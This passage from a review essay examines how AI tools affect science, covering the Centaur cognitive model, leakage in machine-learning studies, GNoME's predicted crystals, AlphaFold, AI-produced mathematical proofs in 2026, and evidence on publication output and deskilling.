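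Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur under more extreme conditions. According to a report in Science quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in a supposed one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues call Psych-101 a valuable resource but object that nothing in Centaur limits it the way human minds are limited. Digit recall is the clearest example, because an LLM can access all the text in its input, however long the list, whereas any theory of human memory has to explain why people stop at about seven.

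Centaur's match with brain scans adds little evidence that it works like a person. Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning made its internal activity a better predictor of people's brain activity, but the average gain in correlation was only 0.007 when people read sentences. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without this fine-tuning can also match brain scans closely. It also reports that other LLMs, given only information about the task's structure, came close to Centaur's fit on the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish planning from simply repeating whatever was rewarded. If systems with different training do about equally well, a good score on that task cannot show which of them, if any, works like a person.

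### Can LLMs stand in for participants?

A simulated substitute for human participants only has to behave realistically, including in experiments nobody has run yet. It does not have to explain anything. Namazova and colleagues compare it to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful to biologists even though it does not model how a protein folds.

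The best-known result in favour comes from Dillion, Tandon, Gu and Gray, who asked in 2023 whether AI language models can replace human participants. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, judge 464 moral scenarios, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Schröder and colleagues returned to such scenarios in a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They changed a few words so that a scenario looked almost the same but meant something quite different. People's ratings changed with the meaning much more than the models' did, and even Centaur's ratings differed from people's. Different LLMs also gave very different answers to new scenarios.

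Both findings can be true. When scenarios range from harmless acts to murder, a model can easily put them in roughly the right order. Its ratings will then correlate highly with people's, even if it misjudges many pairs of similar scenarios. Psychological experiments often depend on such pairs, because researchers change one detail and measure its effect. Published scenarios and ratings may also have been in a model's training data, whereas reworded scenarios were not.

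An average also doesn't show how much people differ. If half of a group rates an act 1 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 4. A model that always answers 4 matches that average with an answer that nobody in the group gave. Binz and colleagues suggest, among other uses, that Centaur could estimate how many participants a planned study will need, and that number depends on how widely people's answers vary. They have some evidence that Centaur reproduces this variation, since its runs on the two-step task included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two, as among people. Researchers would need to make a similar check against human participants for each new kind of experiment.

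In *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, Guest and van Rooij object to any replacement of participants with opaque AI products. The evidence supports a narrower rule, which is that an LLM's answers are not data about people until someone has compared them with people's answers to the same questions. An LLM may still help a researcher spot a confusing question before a study begins.

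### Impossible languages and misleading pictures

Linguists have a similar dispute about what a model's success shows. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease, so we can learn little from them about why human languages are the way they are. An impossible language might form the past tense by placing a marker four words after the verb. Linguists know of no language with a rule that depends on counting words like this.

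*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled or reversed words and some with counting rules. The models learned real English more efficiently, and Kallini and colleagues concluded that LLMs can be useful tools for studying which languages are learnable. In 2025 Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir repeated the method with more languages and more alterations. They found that GPT-2 learned most real languages and their impossible counterparts about equally easily, and concluded that LLMs lack the inborn biases that shape human languages.

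The wider test is more informative, because a bias that shapes all human languages should not show up mainly in English. But both experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so Ziv and colleagues' conclusion about LLMs in general goes beyond their evidence. A model with a different design might have a different bias.

Vision researchers disagree about what it shows when a neural network predicts brain activity well. In these experiments, as The Transmitter describes, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or a person. They use part of the data to work out how the network's internal activity relates to the brain's, then test that relation on the rest. Neural networks were the first models that could predict neural responses. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues object that accurate predictions do not reveal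 which features of the pictures produced them. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and its fur occur together, so a network that relies on fur can predict the responses of a brain that relies on outlines. An experimenter can separate the two by giving a cat's outline the skin of an elephant. In a 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, people mostly classified such pictures by shape, while standard networks mostly used texture.

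This objection is strong because it comes with a remedy. Controlled pictures can show that a model is wrong about a specific feature, as removing the battery from the clocks does. They can also show that a later model has improved.

### The case for AI models

Defenders of AI models argue that a model that performs a real task can expose vagueness in a theory. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, give an example from a long dispute about the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain best known for its role in memory. Some researchers held that people also need it to find the odd one out among "complex" pictures, because damage to it impaired their performance. Others found no such effect. Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through a vision network. People needed the medial temporal lobe when the network could not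 find the odd one out by itself, but not when it could. Researchers had used "complex" for sets of pictures of both kinds, and the network gave them a way to measure the difference.

Carvalho and Lampinen also argue that simple experiments can make rival theories indistinguishable. Earlier studies of how people learn routes used worlds with about 13 locations, where planning a route takes so little effort that it looks the same as remembering one. In larger worlds, people quickly found places they had passed on the way to somewhere else. One existing theory predicted that people would be fast but unable to find such places, while another predicted that they would find them slowly. Carvalho and colleagues proposed that people rehearse possible detours in advance and store the results, and their model then predicted behaviour in a more realistic world.

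Yovel (2025), in *How AI can advance psychological science*, stresses that experimenters can control everything a network learns from, which is impossible with a child. Networks that learn to classify faces show several peculiarities of human face recognition, while networks that learn to classify objects do not. This supports the hypothesis that these peculiarities need mechanisms specialised for faces. Yovel expects better training and design to close many of the remaining gaps between networks and people. Guest and Martin criticise the habit of counting a model's successes in its favour while treating its failures as problems still to be fixed, and they would see Yovel's expectation as an example. This criticism applies less to the face experiments, because the hypothesis would have lost support if networks trained on objects had shown the same effects.

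Even Centaur has helped researchers improve a theory that people can understand, though it supplied none of the explanation itself. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which participants chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another LLM, generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fit the data better than three older theories but much worse than Centaur did. To find where the rule failed, the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. They found that people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings when a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new model fit as well as Centaur.

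### Damage, or a dispute about what a theory is

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Carvalho and Lampinen want models that start from a theory. They exclude black-box models trained to reproduce experimental data, except perhaps as an aid to designing experiments, and they cite Centaur's team for this kind of model. Van Rooij and Guest want psychologists to use more computational tools to build theories. Binz and colleagues describe a predictive model as a first step towards a unified theory and leave the theory to future research.

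Researchers still disagree about whether a neural network can be an explanation. Guest and Martin ask its defenders to identify which property of the network does the explaining. Answering that the network transforms inputs in a complicated way is useless, because that is true of everything the brain does. Yovel's face experiments offer a better answer because they test a specific cause by varying the task a network learned. Finding out whether the same cause operates in people requires evidence from people.

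These experiments show that some claims about Centaur went too far, but none shows that theories in cognitive science have become worse. Other researchers exposed several of Centaur's weaknesses within months of its publication. Evidence of damage would have to come from the field as a whole. For instance, a count might show that fewer papers now propose explanations that an experiment could refute, or that journals increasingly accept high prediction scores in place of such explanations.

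## Audits of AI results and records of scientific output

In the sciences that use machine learning, researchers have rechecked many published papers and counted what scientists publish, but nobody has audited cognitive science's theories as a whole.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information it would not have in real use, which makes its test scores too high. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives an example from a published study, in which a model predicted who had high blood pressure using inputs that included whether patients took drugs for it. Such a model will do very well on old records but be useless for a new, undiagnosed patient. Leakage also occurs when the same patient appears in both the training data and the test data, because the model can then score well by recognising the patient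 instead of the disease.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main case is the prediction of civil wars from facts such as a country's income, poverty rate and form of government. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but several papers in leading journals reported that complex machine-learning models did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on civil war prediction that had tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models were superior.

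In one of the four papers, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data contained information about the test cases. In two others, the researchers incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and in the fourth, they gave their model variables that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the remaining one, their advantage over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

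The errors were in the papers with the most impressive results because leakage raises scores, complex models exploit it more easily than simple ones, and journals favor surprising findings. According to Princeton University's project website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, finding these errors required rerunning the code, because nobody could have caught them by reading the papers.

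The website's latest running count, from May 2024, lists 41 reviews that found errors in 648 papers across 30 fields, up from 294 papers in 17 fields a year earlier. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post on Kapoor and Narayanan's blog AI Snake Oil, suggests that this is a vast underestimate, since researchers have checked few fields.

The website's table allows a rough estimate of the error rate, which the total alone does not give. Twenty of the reviews give the number of papers they examined. Together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%, with results ranging from 15% in a review of brain imaging to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging. Reviewers probably look hardest where they suspect trouble, so the rate for science in general may be lower. A paper with leakage may also have reached a true conclusion, but without good evidence for it.

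This evidence strongly supports the claim that AI-based results are often inflated, but it gives weaker support for blaming hype. Kapoor and Narayanan list hype about commercial AI as one of several likely causes, along with publication bias and a lack of expertise, and did not measure how much each contributes. The oldest review in the table dates from 2001, long before the current enthusiasm for AI.

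The evidence links inflated results more directly to neglected expertise. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) cites research showing that AI developers often treat specialists in other fields as data collectors rather than equal partners, and argues that this leads to errors such as the use of illegitimate input variables. For example, it takes some medical knowledge to notice that a drug included as an input reveals the diagnosis a model is supposed to predict.

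The review with the worst results also comes from medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built models to detect the disease or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 studies and examined the 62 that passed their quality screening. None of the models was of potential clinical use. Leakage appears in 16 of the 62 studies in Princeton University's table, so it was only part of the problem. These teams worked in an emergency with whatever scans they could get, so their record is probably worse than that of medical AI in normal conditions.

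### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had discovered millions of new materials. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* how they generated candidate crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones, and used neural networks to estimate each candidate's energy. They then checked the promising ones with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation and trained the networks on the results. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the networks selected passed the check, compared with less than 6% at the start.

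GNoME found 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable compared with those in existing databases, meaning that their atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other known compounds. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, looked for compounds on GNoME's lists that were credible, new and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. The two chemists went through the first 250 entries of a smaller published list and ten random entries from the full one. They also counted more than 18,000 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities.

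Cheetham and Seshadri's most important objection is that GNoME's calculations leave out disorder. They describe crystals at absolute zero, where every atom has its own position. At the temperatures at which chemists make most compounds, similar metals mix at random over the same positions. One GNoME entry puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. If they mix, as Cheetham and Seshadri expect, the "new" crystal has the same structure as a compound described in 1960. All ten of the random entries had known counterparts of this kind.

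Ten is a small sample. Even if a quarter of the list had no known counterpart, ten random picks would include none of those entries about 6% of the time, so the list could contain tens of thousands of new structures. Cheetham and Seshadri expect it to contain some strikingly novel compounds, and they found the predicted compositions credible overall.

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, examined the whole GNoME database with a classifier trained on crystals that people have made. It predicts that 80–84% of GNoME's structures would be disordered in reality, compared with 35% of the crystals in its training data. The classifier is right 90% of the time on familiar kinds of compound, but many of GNoME's are unfamiliar, so Jakob and colleagues consider the estimate quite uncertain. They also call databases like GNoME invaluable, because an ordered structure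 can still help estimate a disordered material's properties.

In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind said that it stood by all the paper's claims. It said that using known structures with different elements was deliberate, and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. The paper counts 736 of these, but chemists made them independently, so they show that GNoME's predictions can be right, not that it helped anyone find new materials. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, later gave an example of it helping chemists, who used its predicted stabilities to guide the synthesis of new chlorides.

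GNoME is a good example of hype about a useful tool. Its networks are much better than earlier ones at finding candidates that pass a stability calculation. The exaggeration was calling those candidates discovered materials before anyone had made them or found a use for them.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has disavowed the best-known evidence that AI speeds up such research in practice. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the result, and other researchers and journalists cited it widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

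### AlphaFold's blind test

AlphaFold, the protein program that Centaur's critics used as a comparison, has much better evidence behind it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give competing teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Teams can't train their models on unpublished shapes, so this design prevents the most obvious forms of leakage.

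Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone in the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The civil-war researchers could see all their data while they built their models, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend contests with hidden test data as one remedy.

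AlphaFold also depended on experts. Its developers trained it on protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century, and other laboratories measured the structures that confirmed its predictions.

### Why a checked proof is hard to inflate

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are roughly well-behaved transformations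 of a space. The question was whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no.

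Both proofs passed a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A mistake or a flattering choice in the test data, the rival methods compared or the measure of success can raise a prediction score, but it does not affect whether a proof is valid. Even if leakage had let a model copy the whole argument from its training data, the theorem would still be true, although the model would deserve no credit for finding the proof.

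People can still exaggerate what a proof establishes. A checker confirms the formal statement it receives, which may not be what the announcement describes. It would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 100, because there are no such primes. Human experts therefore have to confirm that the statement means what it should and explain how much of a problem it settles. OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes proof needed an outside force, and a later, heavily AI-assisted proof by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge did not, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

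These results refute the Radboud researchers' claim that AI cannot produce real academic work. The worry about illusions of understanding remains, since a mathematician can rely on a checked theorem without knowing why it is true.

### Credit and pressure

A proof checker also cannot identify whose ideas a proof uses. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That result is half of another Millennium Prize problem. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

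The Navier–Stokes dispute is harder to judge because outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to settle it. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two preceding months could not have influenced its model.

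The Yang–Mills complaint partly supports the critics' argument that AI hides other people's labour. But mathematicians had laid the groundwork for the proof, and it took specialists to judge both the result and the missing credit, so the case does not show that AI has made expertise unnecessary.

The astrophysicist François Rincon sees such results mainly as a form of pressure. *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI* (Rincon, 2026) responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 7 October. Rincon reads the release as marketing that plays on researchers' fear of missing out by suggesting that nobody can do leading research any longer without OpenAI's tools. In one week, about five senior colleagues had told Rincon that refusing AI was like refusing to use a computer. Several younger colleagues had confided that they felt sick about AI taking over their departments.

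This is one person's experience, as is the mathematician David Bachman's impression that academics now hear more warnings about hype than hype itself. Both may be accurate about their own surroundings. Rincon's complaint also doesn't depend on the proofs being wrong, because researchers who refuse the tools stand to lose more if the tools work well.

### Do AI users narrow science?

Large publication records suggest that researchers have a career incentive to use AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked a sample of its labels against those of experts. The model identified 310,957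 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, which could explain the gap. The gap remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. They acknowledge, however, that they cannot fully establish cause.

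To measure the range of topics, they used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal samples of AI papers and other papers, and measured how far each sample spread from its centre. The AI papers' spread was 4.63% smaller. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers concentrate on popular problems without building on each other's work. The most likely reason they found for the narrower range is that researchers apply AI where data are plentiful.

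Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI are more alike than papers that do not, but this does not show that AI "shrinks" the range of topics that science studies, as they write. Papers that use electron microscopes might well be more alike too, without microscopes having narrowed science. AI narrows science as a whole only if it draws researchers away from other topics, and since fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, other work still covers most topics. The risk is greater if AI use keeps growing quickly, as it has so far. Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots.

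Teams that used AI had on average 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the difference in senior scientists was much smaller. If AI does work that used to train beginners, a field could later run short of experts. But computational projects may always have needed fewer people than laboratory work, and junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead research.

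### More papers, and what they cost

On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to the Times Higher Education article *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

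These totals cannot show how much of the growth is due to AI, or how many of the extra papers are poor. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it follows individual authors and checks the abstracts of about two million preprints for signs of LLM use. After authors apparently began using LLMs, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable authors who did not, and over 50% more on two servers for biology and social science. The gains were largest for researchers who were probably not native speakers of English. These comparisons are better evidence than totals that LLMs increased output, though people who write more papers also have more chances of being identified as LLM users.

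Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing is no longer a sign of good research. In papers written without LLMs, more complex language was associated with a better chance of publication in a journal, but in LLM-assisted papers the relationship was reversed. Editors and reviewers have lost a quick way to sort submissions just as the number of submissions is rising. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* quotes a comparison of speeding up science with AI to widening a road when traffic is held up at a tollbooth. If careful review is what holds up science, producing more manuscripts only makes the wait for review longer.

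Scientists report both wider use of AI and more doubt about it. In the publisher Wiley's survey *ExplanAItions* (2025), which had more than 2,400 respondents, 84% used AI in their work, up from 57% a year earlier. Most said it made them more efficient, but the share worried about errors and invented facts rose from 51% to 64%. Because the survey records opinions, it cannot show whether AI caused any gain in efficiency, or reveal a loss of skill that respondents may not notice in themselves.

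None of these records tests what researchers can still do without AI, but a study of doctors shows how such a test might work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced a tool that highlights suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. Differences between the patients, or a heavier workload, could explain some of that drop. Randomly assigning the tool to doctors would help separate these causes from a loss of skill.
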